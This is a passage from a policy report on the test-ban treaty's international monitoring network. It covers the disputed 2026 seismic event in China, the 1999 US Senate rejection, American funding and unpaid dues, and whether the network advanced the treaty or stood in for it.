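On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave a time of 9:18 GMT and a magnitude of 2.75. In a second statement that day, also from CTBTO (2026), Floyd said the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at about that time. Both were far below roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the network can identify a nuclear test, so the data alone could not establish their cause. Floyd's two statements are compatible, but the first was easier to misread as ruling out a test.

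A rough calculation shows why the signal settles so little. If the yield formula *m* = *a* + *b* log *Y* is used with *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75, values that seismologists have applied to Semipalatinsk, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a National Academies estimate that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The same signal could then come from a muffled explosion of about 110 to 220 tonnes. It could also come from a small earthquake. (The formula is less reliable for events this small, so these figures are only illustrative.)

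Yeaw's case rested on recordings from Makanchi, a station in Kazakhstan in the Commission's network, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. He compared them with recordings of past explosions and earthquakes and called the event a probable explosion. NORSAR also found a signal and agreed that some of its features could fit an explosion. But it warned that earthquakes can look similar when the evidence comes mainly from one good station, and it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Recording such a weak signal was an achievement for the network, but the analysts could not agree on what it was.

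Had the treaty been in force in 2020, the United States would have had a fair chance of learning what happened. It could have demanded an answer within days and then asked for an inspection, though it would have had to win 30 votes with ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would look for traces such as argon-37, a radioactive gas that underground nuclear explosions produce. Half of it decays every 35 days, so they would need to arrive within months. They would also need to know where to look, because the treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 km apart. The Commission's estimated locations for the two events are nearly 60 km apart, so one inspection could not have covered both.

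It is too late for an inspection now, because the gas has decayed and a treaty does not normally apply to events before it entered into force. PISM (2026), a Polish foreign-policy institute, concludes that the passage of time and the lack of inspections make it hard to settle the dispute objectively in favour of either government. Both governments are also among the nine whose missing ratifications prevent inspections.

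### Ways around the entry rule

The most developed proposal is provisional application, in which willing states agree to follow a treaty before it enters into force. This would go further than provisional operation, because the states would accept the treaty's obligations as well as run its equipment. The Vienna Convention allows it if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, governed much of world trade provisionally for decades and never formally entered into force.

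Aust and colleagues examined provisional application of the test-ban treaty and found it complicated and of little benefit. The treaty has no clause allowing it, so states would need a separate agreement. A group of states could in theory make one, but the stations' data links, the data centre and the inspection equipment belong to the Commission, where the United States and China have a say. Those two seem unlikely to agree to hand the assets over to a smaller group. The Commission has no power to carry out inspections, so the group would have to pay for a second organisation to do that. Russia, which had ratified at the time, would probably have refused inspections that the United States and China did not also accept.

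The entry rule in Article XIV is hard to change because only parties can use the treaty's amendment procedure, and there are no parties until the treaty enters into force. The states that negotiated the treaty could agree on a different rule, but they include the governments now blocking it. Supporters could instead write a new treaty with the same ban and an easier entry rule, but each would have to ratify again. Some might refuse because they accepted the original on the understanding that every nuclear-armed state would be bound.

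Even if the entry rule were changed, the effect would be smaller than it seems, because seven of the nine missing states have nuclear weapons. A treaty among the present ratifiers would bind only two nuclear-armed states, Britain and France, and neither has tested since the 1990s. Inspectors could visit Norway or Brazil but would have no right to enter China, Russia or the United States. The rule is a bad one if the aim is to get a treaty into force quickly, but removing it would not persuade the states whose tests people worry about.

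More modest steps need no change in the law. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that nuclear-armed states volunteer information about their test sites and invite one another to visit. Governments may not agree to do so. According to the Star Tribune, Yeaw said that China had already refused to allow seismic stations as close to its Lop Nor test site as the United States allows to its own in Nevada.

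## Why does the United States fund a network for a treaty it rejected?

In February 2026, American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test, citing evidence that included recordings from a station in the test-ban network. The United States has helped pay for that network since the 1990s, although the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999. American governments have wanted to know whether other countries are testing, and the United States can get the network's data without ratifying the treaty because it has signed it. Since 2025, however, its payments have become unreliable.

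### The Senate vote of October 1999

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it and one voted "present", leaving it 19 votes short (Voteview, *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325*). Only four Republicans supported it (Swan, 1999, *Senate-Test Ban Vote*). It was the first arms control agreement the Senate had rejected in the nuclear age (Dannheisser, 1999, *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*).

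Senators held three days of hearings the week before. According to the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty, the hearings dealt with whether the United States could tell if others were cheating and whether it could keep its own weapons reliable without exploding any.

Opponents argued that a determined government could hide small tests. Supporters conceded that detection would never be perfect. One of them, in a speech reproduced by GovInfo, the US government's publishing service, argued from a "balance of risks". The speaker said the United States had an enormous lead in nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan had just tested, and North Korea might be next, so limits on everybody's testing would suit the United States better than no limits. Both sides were arguing about a planned network, whose first station was not certified until 2000, so the vote is little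 evidence of whether a working network can win over doubters.

The second question was about the United States' own weapons, not about detecting other countries' tests. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and was relying on a programme called stockpile stewardship, in which scientists study ageing warheads through inspections, laboratory experiments and computer simulations. Opponents thought it reckless to give up testing permanently before anyone knew whether the programme would work. One opponent, also in a speech published by GovInfo, called the treaty a form of unilateral disarmament. Even a flawless monitoring network would not have persuaded a senator who believed that the United States might need to test.

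The timing also worked against the treaty. Republican leaders held no hearings on it for two years, then scheduled a vote at about two weeks' notice when Democrats demanded action. Supporters soon realised they would lose and tried to postpone the vote. A compromise that would probably have delayed the matter until 2001 failed hours before the vote, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), a US government news service's account of the day. Even John Warner, a Republican who opposed the treaty as written, had wanted to avoid an outright defeat because of the message it would send abroad.

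Some opponents wanted the Senate to reject the treaty rather than shelve it, for legal reasons. Material in the Congressional Record (1999) for 12 October warns that shelving the treaty would let it "continue to bind the United States for the foreseeable future". The writer evidently thought that Clinton's signature had created obligations and a vote was needed to end them.

Many of the Republicans who voted no still wanted the American moratorium on testing to continue, according to the same news service's *Congressional Report* (1999) of 15 October. Having rejected the treaty without resuming tests, the United States had a strong interest in monitoring other countries for tests. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* predicted that rejection would deprive the country of the benefits of both the monitoring network and on-site inspections. It was right about inspections, but the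 United States kept its access to the network's data and its seat on the Preparatory Commission because it remained a signatory.

### The American bill

The United States is the Commission's largest contributor. In 2007 its share was nearly a quarter of an annual budget of about $100 million, according to The Washington Times (2007). During the Biden administration, Thomas DiNanno, who has since become under secretary of state for arms control, criticised the annual payment, which was then $29 million. In *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, he compares it with the 22% American share of the UN's assessed budget. A 22% share of the Commission's 2026 budget of about $139 million would be roughly $31 million.

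These are small sums by military standards. If the American share has stayed between 22% and 25%, the Commission has billed the United States for roughly $700 million of the $3.1 billion it budgeted between 1997 and 2025. DiNanno puts the price of one B-21 bomber at $700 million.

The United States also spends money outside its assessed share. The Defense Department runs and maintains the network's stations on American territory at its own expense. DiNanno calls this double billing, because the country pays for its own stations and also helps pay for everyone else's. He wants the Commission to cover most of the cost of the American stations. In 2011 the State Department also announced voluntary contributions, including up to $25.5 million to rebuild a hydroacoustic station, which uses underwater microphones, in the Crozet Islands, a French territory in the southern Indian Ocean. This spending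 suggests that the government cared about more than the treaty's symbolism.

### Paying for monitoring but not inspections

George W. Bush opposed the treaty but not the network. In 2001 his administration told the Commission that it would no longer fund or take part in preparations for on-site inspections, but it continued to support the monitoring stations and the data centre. This was consistent with opposing the treaty, since inspections could begin only after it entered into force.

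The United States fell behind even on its payments for monitoring. By May 2007 it owed $38 million, accumulated since 2002, and had just lost its vote in the Commission. The debt averages about $7 million a year, perhaps 30% of the American bill. Inspection work was a small part of the Commission's budget, so the American refusal to fund it can explain only some of the shortfall. Officials in Vienna told The Washington Times that they could not finish the network without the money, and that other countries might start withholding their dues too.

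Barack Obama reversed the policy in 2009. American experts rejoined the work on inspections, and he promised in Prague to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively". He never had the votes, and after Republicans gained six Senate seats in 2010 he focused on New START, a treaty with Russia limiting long-range weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. His administration did support funding the Commission. In one budget debate, the US government told other members that a budget rising only with inflation was not "a tenable option", because it would not allow the Commission to both maintain its existing stations and build new ones.

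Donald Trump's first administration said it would not ask the Senate to reconsider the treaty, but it promised to keep supporting the monitoring network and not to test nuclear weapons unless the safety or effectiveness of the arsenal required it. In one of the last speeches for the treaty before the 1999 vote, Joe Biden had warned that the whole system of arms control was at stake, according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). As president, he supported the treaty but did not try to bring it back to the Senate.

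Four presidents with very different opinions of the treaty thus funded the monitoring, though they differed over inspections. Bush's choice of what to fund suggests a substitution effect, but it does not prove that the data made ratification less likely, since his administration would have opposed the treaty anyway.

### Congress and the effect of a signature

In September 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers declared that a nuclear test would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty, a phrase from the Vienna Convention's rule on what signatories must not do. Eight days later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2310, which took note of the declaration and urged states to give the Commission full financial and technical support. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) interprets the declaration as publicly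 stating an obligation that signatories already had.

Republicans in Congress saw the resolution as an attempt to get round the Senate. In early 2017 Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Joe Wilson introduced bills to cut off American money for the Commission, except for the monitoring system, and to declare that the resolution did not oblige the United States to avoid undermining the treaty. Congress put similar language into the defence authorisation act for 2018. DiNanno says that, as a result, American money may support the monitoring system but not "overhead costs in Vienna".

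The financial limit may constrain the Commission less than it appears to. About 80% of the Commission's budget goes to verification, and the American share is under a quarter, so the Commission could in principle spend all of the American money on monitoring and use other members' money for everything else. But other members, some of whom also have doubts about parts of the budget, can see from the limit that a large contributor may choose what it pays for.

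Whether the United States still has legal obligations under the treaty is a harder question. DiNanno maintains that it has none, because the Bush administration publicly renounced them. A signatory can end its duty that way, and Bush's officials said that they would not seek ratification. But they never sent the UN a formal notice about the test ban, as they did in 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Obama then said for eight years that the United States intended to ratify, which makes it hard to argue that any earlier renunciation still stands. The Trump administration can argue more convincingly from its own opposition to ratification, but it too has left the signature in place. If it withdrew the signature, the United States would probably lose its membership of the Commission.

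### What the money buys

The network's most obvious attraction is access to other countries' territory. China would not let the US Air Force run a detector on its territory, but it hosts stations for the Commission, as does Russia. In 2025 the Commission certified an infrasound station in China, and technicians made maintenance visits to two Chinese stations that sample the air for radioactivity, according to CTBTO.

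This access depends on the host country. DiNanno complains that China frequently blocks data from its stations, and that a Russian station shut down in 2019 after an accident with a nuclear-powered missile, possibly to conceal the fallout. These are serious weaknesses, though a station that stops sending data at a suspicious moment gives other governments a reason to look more closely.

The United States also has its own Atomic Energy Detection System, run by the Air Force. It has seismic stations, aircraft that collect radioactive debris, and satellite sensors that detect the flash of an explosion above ground, while the treaty's network has no satellites. The Air Force can also concentrate on the countries that most worry Washington, whereas the Commission's stations are spread around the world. In 2012 a National Academies panel judged American capabilities superior to the Commission's.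 So the network probably adds little to what the American government would learn anyway about the largest explosions.

The United States' own monitoring system is less useful for persuading others. To show its evidence, the government would have to reveal how well its sensors work, and foreign governments have little reason to trust data that an accuser keeps secret. All signatories can examine the Commission's recordings. When North Korea tested nuclear weapons, other countries did not have to rely on Washington's claims, and the European Union still describes the network's data on those tests as indispensable.

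The 2026 accusation against China shows that shared data was both valuable and inconvenient to the United States. Foreign seismologists could check the American evidence, but they did not confirm the charge, and China cited the Commission in its own defence. In *The CTBT at 30* (October 2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, still described the accusations as unconfirmed. A government relying only on secret intelligence would have had less evidence to offer but would have been harder to contradict.

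### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department would carry out such tests, quickly denied that any nuclear explosions were planned. The next month the United States cast the only vote against a draft UN resolution calling for the treaty to enter into force, according to IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025).

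The meaning of "equal" was unclear for months. The United States, like other nuclear powers, already carries out subcritical experiments, which the treaty allows. In these, chemical explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A supercritical test does start one, and the nuclear powers all understand the treaty to ban such tests at any yield. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) traces the president's complaint to a 2021 State Department report, which concluded that Russia, and possibly China, had carried out supercritical tests at very low yields. DiNanno confirmed the connection in his February speech to the Conference on Disarmament, saying that the president was referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' own moratoria.

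The argument for testing has therefore changed since 1999, when opponents of the treaty worried that old warheads might stop working. The Foreign Service Journal notes that officials had certified the arsenal only weeks before the president's post, so a sudden technical problem would have been a surprise. The complaint now is that rivals are getting away with tests that the United States denies itself. Better monitoring is directly relevant to that complaint. But the existing network probably can't identify tests as small as the ones in question, and it might also miss an equally small American test.

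According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion by late September 2026, and Trump had not repeated the threat. In April, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (Lederer, 2026) reported that Robert Floyd, who heads the Commission, had suggested that the United States, Russia and China ratify the treaty together. None of the three has taken up the idea.

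### Unpaid dues

The United States paid only part of its bill for 2025, according to the year-end edition of CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The list gives no amounts, but the Commission's collection rate shows that about 16% of the money due from all members was missing. The American share is about 22%, so even if the United States owed the entire shortfall, it must have paid at least a quarter of its bill.

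The next year began worse, with the United States missing from CTBTO's August list of states that had paid any of their 2026 dues. As of 23 August, the list showed 95 states that had paid in full, including Israel and Egypt, which have not ratified the treaty either. Another 27 had paid in part, including China and Russia.

This alone does not prove that Washington has decided to stop paying, because it often pays international organisations late in the year. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs* shows how the White House budget office released money for 2025 and 2026 from an account that the State Department has previously used to pay the Commission. It lists $95 million for the International Atomic Energy Agency but has no line for the Commission. The missing line is also only weak evidence that payments have stopped, because another $31 million, about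 the size of a year's dues, is not assigned to anything.

Other members have been preparing for a long shortfall. In May, the European Union asked the Commission's secretariat for contingency plans in case contributions stayed unpaid, and warned of growing "technical debt", meaning postponed repairs and replacements (*EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session*, 2026). As of June, members had not yet agreed on the budget for 2027 (*EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session*, 2026).

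The European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-seventh session* (2026), prepared for a meeting that opened on 25 August, was somewhat more reassuring about the network. The stations had kept delivering a high proportion of their data in the first half of the year. But the EU was worried about the budget freeze and urged "all States Signatories without exception" to pay what they owed. It did not name the United States. The freeze makes late payment more damaging because, at 3% inflation, a budget frozen for two years buys about 6% less by the end, even if every member pays.

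The American funding limits reported in October 2026 should be considered separately. On 20 October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described restrictions affecting two leading nonproliferation agencies. The detailed figures published that autumn concern a different body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The United States had paid about 20% of its 2026 dues there, according to *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (ПРАЙМ, 2026), a Russian agency's summary of a Washington Post report. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that by late November the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of US arrears, and might have to pause its work on destroying munitions in Syria.

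These figures help to interpret the test-ban network's arrears, though they are not evidence of a new limit on its funding. The United States ratified the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, the year it came into force, but has also fallen behind on its dues to the organisation that implements that treaty. Ratifying the test-ban treaty would therefore not necessarily have protected the network's funding.

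## Did the working network bring the treaty closer or take its place?

By the end of 2025 the Preparatory Commission had certified about nine-tenths of the facilities in the treaty's monitoring plan, yet the treaty was no closer to entering into force than in 2008. This is some evidence against the idea that a working network builds momentum for a treaty. It does not prove that the network took the treaty's place, because governments may have stayed out for reasons that monitoring could not affect. Better evidence comes from what particular governments did as the network improved.

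### Stations and ratifications

The table covers both monitoring stations and the laboratories that analyse their radioactive samples, for a planned total of 337 facilities. The 2015 figures come from Oleson (2015), in *Beyond the bomb*, and the 2025 figures come from CTBTO.

| Date | Certified facilities | Ratifications | Ratifications among the 44 required states |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1996 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
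| End of 2000 | The first few | About 70 | 30 |
| April 2015 | About 285 | 164 | 36 |
| 2019 | 300 | 168 | 36 |
| End of 2025 | 307 | 178 | 35 |

Thirty of the 44 required states ratified before most of the network was built. Over the next 25 years the Commission built nearly all of it, but the number of required states that had ratified rose by a net of only five. Ukraine, Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Vietnam and Colombia had ratified by 2008, Indonesia followed in 2012, and Russia withdrew in 2023. Total ratifications more than doubled over the same period, but nearly all the new ratifiers had no nuclear weapons programme to give up.

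These figures are weak evidence about cause. Both totals were bound to rise over time, so they would have moved together even if neither affected the other. The states that were easiest to persuade also ratified first, which made a slowdown likely however good the network became. But the figures rule out the most optimistic version of the momentum effect, in which a nearly complete network is enough to persuade the holdouts to ratify. Israel is the fairest test because it is the only holdout that has asked for a complete verification system. It has not ratified, but preparations for inspections lag behind the stations, and Israel has other conditions too.

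In early 2014, China let the stations on its territory start sending data to Vienna. Lassina Zerbo, who then headed the Commission, called this "a big step", and Oleson mentions it as a possible sign that China was warming to the treaty. China has since taken a larger part in the monitoring, but it still has not ratified the treaty.

Some ratifications may owe more to the Commission's diplomats than to its instruments. CTBTO attributes Tonga's ratification in 2026 to years of contact with Tongan leaders, including a visit by the Commission's head. This is a kind of momentum effect, since an interim body with money for travel can keep urging governments to ratify. Such persistence seems to work best on governments with little at stake.

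### The National Academies reports

The United States is the clearest test of the momentum effect. When the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents cited doubts about detection as one reason. The country's leading scientific body later examined those doubts twice.

The first report, *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), came from the National Academy of Sciences. Its panel included three former directors of American nuclear weapons laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. The panel concluded that a complete and properly funded network would let analysts detect a 0.1-kiloton explosion in hard rock anywhere in Europe, Asia, North Africa or North America, and identify it as an explosion. The limit could be ten times higher in loose, dry sediment. The panel judged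 that nobody could confidently hide an underground test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons.

The panel also illustrated why nearby stations matter. Western seismologists had monitored the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk from a distance for decades. After the Soviet Union broke up, they obtained recordings from stations in Central Asia and found 26 nuclear explosions at the site that they had missed, most of them below 1 kiloton.

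The National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, returned to the subject in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Most of the seismic stations were working by then. The new panel put the detection limit for an unmuffled explosion well below 1 kiloton worldwide. It counted an explosion as detectable if there was a 90% chance that enough stations would record it to locate it. A country testing on the northern continents would have to stay below 1 kiloton to keep its risk of detection to 10%, even if it fully muffled the explosion in a cavity.

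A weapons programme usually needs more than one test, so even a 10% chance of detecting each test makes the programme much more likely to be detected. If those chances are independent, the network has a 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, chance of detecting at least one of seven tests. The panel thought that Russia or China would need several tests of more than a kiloton each before trusting a really new type of strategic weapon, and that other countries would probably detect those tests.

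The panel also found that the United States could keep its existing weapons safe and reliable without testing, as long as it paid for the necessary scientists and facilities. Supporters of the treaty therefore had a technical answer to both main objections from 1999.

The answer was incomplete. The panel accepted that a nuclear power might learn something useful from very small hidden tests, and that a country with enough nuclear material could build a simple fission weapon without testing it. It argued that the United States could respond to such threats without resuming its own tests. This was a judgement about military consequences, so a senator could accept all the seismology and still disagree.

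### Why no second vote followed

The Obama administration requested the second report when it planned to bring the treaty back to the Senate, according to Corden, who reviewed the Academies' work. But by 30 March 2012, when the Council released the report, Republican gains had made the necessary votes even harder to win. In *CTBT or Not, Nuclear Test Detection and Monitoring Remains Critical*, World Politics Review predicted that the report would inform whichever administration won that November.

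A technical report could win over only senators whose objections were technical. Better seismometers would not address the objections Spring (1999) raised in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Writing in the week before the 1999 vote, Spring objected that the ban would be permanent and warned that overambitious arms control often backfires.

Meanwhile, the argument about detection moved to smaller explosions, from the tests below 1 kiloton that worried seismologists in 1969 to the far weaker signal behind the 2026 accusation against China. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of every size, and the network would always miss those below some size, however sensitive it becomes. A government that demands near-certainty can therefore object indefinitely, and may do so sincerely.

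American scientists are still working on the problem. They recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear test, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). The 2012 panel had recommended experiments on muffling in different kinds of rock.

More stations may also be the wrong way to settle the present dispute. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, suggested that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments to confirm that the experiments complied with the treaty. The Arms Control Association says that it and other groups proposed confidence-building measures at the test sites as early as 2005, and that some governments dismissed the idea as premature. On-site checks would give inspectors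 the close access that distant seismometers cannot provide, but they require the consent of governments that distrust one another.

### Gallagher's argument

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that better detection did not settle the matter because disputes about verification often reflect disagreements about whether to have the agreement at all.

In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) identifies two obstacles to agreement on verification. The first is inherent in the problem, because rivals have to judge each other's conduct with no authority above them, and each worries that the other will cheat or use inspections to spy. The second is tactical, because people use arguments about verification to get the security policy they already want. Opponents of serious arms control can exploit the real difficulties, for example by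 insisting on terms that the other side will not accept. She concludes that governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want the agreement and believe that workable checks will not cost too much.

Her history ends with the Reagan administration's unusually candid announcement that a comprehensive test ban was not an American priority, even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily.

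Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification*, published in 1999, the year of the Senate vote, concentrates on how coalitions are slowly built within and between divided countries. Gallagher argued that the end of the Cold War had not settled how much verification was enough, or what kind, and that compromises over these questions would continue to affect whether major agreements were ratified.

In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) found a similar mixture in the American and Soviet talks of 1982 to 1990 on the two treaties limiting the size of explosions. They write that people misused technical arguments for political ends. But they also credit the talks with new procedures and a change in attitudes about Soviet compliance, so technical arguments that are partly a pretext can still lead to useful work.

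A weakness of Gallagher's theory is that nobody can tell from a senator's speech whether a doubt about detection is sincere. A more useful test is whether the objection goes away once the technical problem is solved. That happened with the treaties limiting the size of explosions, but by then the administration also wanted to ratify them, which fits her condition that the important players must want the agreement. Opposition to the comprehensive ban remained even though detection improved a great deal. This also fits her theory, though less neatly, because small explosions are still hard to identify and some of the doubt is reasonable.

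Politicians can also abuse this argument by treating every technical objection from a rival as bad faith. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (September 2026) reported that Russian officials blamed the treaty's failure on American unwillingness to accept international limits. They have a point about the Senate, but Russia has withdrawn its own ratification.

### Do states that have not ratified get the same data?

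Every signatory is entitled to the same data, whether or not it has ratified. According to the CTBTO, about 2,000 authorised users in 153 signatory states had access in mid-2025, and 34 signatories did not yet have it. Only nine signatories had not ratified then, so at least 25 of the 34 without access had ratified. Whether a state uses the data evidently depends more on its expertise and equipment than on ratification.

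A holdout would not gain access to inspections by ratifying either, at least not soon. Nine required ratifications are missing, so a state that ratified would still have to wait for the other eight before the inspection system took effect. A ratifying state gets a full say at the conferences on entry into force, but that is a small reward for giving up nuclear testing.

The network could have taken the treaty's place under these conditions, but there is much less evidence that it did. None of the nine governments cites its access to the data as a reason for delay, though a government content with the arrangement would have little reason to say so.

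India and Pakistan offer a partial test of whether access to the data could draw states into the treaty. Either could have obtained the data at any time since 1996 by signing, without ratifying, but the data has not outweighed their political reasons for staying out. They may not need it much, because research institutions around the world run thousands of seismometers to study earthquakes and publish many of the recordings. Since access did not persuade these two states to sign, the threat of losing it would probably not have persuaded many others to ratify.

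The American case is harder to judge. The Senate rejected the treaty before the network had any certified stations, so satisfaction with the data cannot explain that vote, though it might have reduced the pressure for another one. The 2002 panel warned that losing access to the data would be a setback for American monitoring, and the 2012 panel urged the government to support the network "whether or not the CTBT enters into force". This was sensible advice, but it also implied that the United States could have much of the benefit without the treaty. If the United States had needed to ratify the treaty to get the data, supporters would have had one more argument in the Senate, but nothing suggests that it would have won them the 19 votes they lacked in 1999.

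Restricting the data to ratifiers would also have given the United States and China little reason to host stations and help pay for the network. About a tenth of the working stations in 2015 were in the United States, and China hosts stations as well. It may not have been possible to build a global network without giving holdouts the data.

### Tsunami warnings and twenty-year plans

Planners had expected to spend about three years preparing the verification system. By 2015, Zerbo told Oleson, the Commission was running the network "as if we were into force". He still hoped the treaty would take effect, and diplomats were still pressing for it, but he described operating and maintaining the existing equipment as the Commission's biggest challenge. This is roughly what we would expect to see inside the Commission if the network had become entrenched.

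The Commission has since adopted longer plans. The Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025) reports a talk by Xyoli Pérez Campos, who directs the monitoring system. She described a maintenance strategy that always covers the next 20 years, and said that she and her colleagues would like to preserve the network "for eternity". In mid-2025 the Commission employed 340 people from 92 countries. It had also trained about 240 people to carry out inspections that cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

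The network's users have changed too. At first some members thought the data should be used only to monitor nuclear tests. In December 2004, the Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 200,000 people. The stations had picked up the event, and members soon agreed to let tsunami warning centres use the data. The Commission now has agreements to supply data to such centres in 21 countries.

Scientists have found other uses for the network. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, it tracked radioactive material from the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant. Two years later its infrasound stations recorded the meteor over Chelyabinsk in Russia, and some in Alaska picked up the sound three times as it travelled around the world. Researchers also use the data to follow whales and study volcanic eruptions, and they get it free if their projects are approved.

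These civil uses also help the network detect nuclear tests. Randy Bell, who ran the data centre in 2015, pointed out that a scientist looking for whales or meteors might develop a better way to separate weak signals from noise, which analysts could then use to find smaller explosions. Civil use is therefore poor evidence that the Commission has drifted away from the test ban.

The new users have not made the Commission's funding secure either. Its budget rose 11%, from about $126 million in 2015 to $139 million in 2025. Even at 2% annual inflation, the 2025 budget would buy about 9% less than the 2015 one, though this comparison is rough because the Commission budgets partly in euros. The later budget freeze and unpaid dues have made matters worse. The Commission's trouble paying for repairs suggests that it lacks powerful protectors.

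The paying members have also not accepted the provisional arrangement as permanent. At a meeting in Vienna in August 2026, the European Union urged the remaining states to ratify "without any preconditions or further delay", according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). The network has lasted for decades without a binding treaty. But the Commission's mandate has no end date, so the network might have lasted this long even if tsunami centres and whale researchers had never used its data.

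### The testing record since 1996

Defenders of the network can point to the fall in testing. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1996, or about 40 a year. They have declared fewer than a dozen tests in the three decades since. *30 years later* (2026), from the international physicians' group IPPNW, recounts that India and Pakistan each held a short series in 1998 and that North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

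The network cannot have caused the fall in nuclear testing, because the fall came first. At most, it has helped to keep an existing halt going. The five recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing by the time the treaty opened for signature, with China the last to stop, in July 1996. India and Pakistan stopped in 1998, two years before the Commission certified its first station. North Korea, the only country known to have tested since then, did so while the network was working and announced its tests.

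Computer simulation and laboratory experiments have made it easier for nuclear powers to go without testing. The National Research Council noted in 2012 that the nuclear powers had maintained their arsenals without testing, and that Russia and China had also modernised theirs. These methods rely heavily on data from old tests, so they mostly help countries that have already carried out many. They cannot explain why countries without nuclear weapons have refrained from testing. Nearly all of those countries had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them.

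North Korea's nuclear tests show what the network itself contributed. Twenty-two of its stations recorded the first test in 2006, and analysts could narrow the location to an area of 880 square kilometres. In 2017, 189 stations recorded a much larger test, and analysts could narrow the location to 109 square kilometres, partly because of the added stations. The data reached signatories almost immediately, so governments could condemn the tests without relying on American intelligence.

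The network's data can also clear a country of suspicion. In October 2024 the network recorded two small seismic events in northern Iran that analysts concluded were natural. Tensions between Iran and its rivals were high that year, so a false report of an Iranian nuclear test could have been dangerous. This benefit does not depend on the treaty's legal status, and simulation and moratoria cannot provide it.

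The network's effect on the norm against testing is harder to isolate. The CTBTO credits the treaty and its verification system with contributing to a powerful norm. That is plausible, since a norm is easier to sustain when violators expect others to notice. But the UN Security Council condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests in June 1998, before the network was working, so the norm already had considerable force. In late 2025 both Russia and the United States threatened to resume testing, and in September 2026 the Arms Control Association believed that the White House was still considering its options. The American complaint is about tests too small for the network to identify, so the network's limits can also weaken the norm.

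The remaining defence of the network is that it would be ready if politics changed. Certifying the first 300 facilities took about two decades. If the United States under Obama and the other holdout states had ratified the treaty around 2010, a network started only then would have left it without effective monitoring for years. No one has needed this readiness yet, but members' money has paid for working monitoring in the meantime.

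| Prediction | Observation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum: holdouts ratify as the network improves | The 44 required states have produced no net gain since 2008, and the US Senate has not voted again despite two favourable technical reports | Strong evidence that a working network is not enough; weak evidence on whether it helped in individual cases |
| Substitution: states take the data and feel less need to ratify | Signatories get the same data whether or not they ratify, but no holdout gives this as a reason to wait | Strong on access; weak on any effect on decisions |
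| Entrenchment: staff, budgets and users sustain the interim body without a treaty | The Commission has lasted three decades and gained civil users, but it faces a frozen budget and unpaid dues | Strong on survival; weak on whether civil users are the cause |
| Restraint: fear of detection reduces testing | Declared tests are rare, but the main nuclear powers stopped before the network existed | Strong evidence that the network did not start the halt; moderate evidence that it helps to sustain it |

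## What happened when other arms control verification was built first?

The test-ban treaty is a single case with an unusual rule for entry into force, so its record can't show what usually happens when governments build verification early. The table covers five other efforts. Only the preparations for the chemical weapons treaty led to a binding agreement, and governments had already signed that treaty when the work began.

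| Effort | Product | Builders | Intended next step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | A way to confirm weapons plutonium without revealing designs, and a nearly finished model agreement | United States, Russia, International Atomic Energy Agency | Agreements placing surplus plutonium under inspection | Governments never negotiated them |
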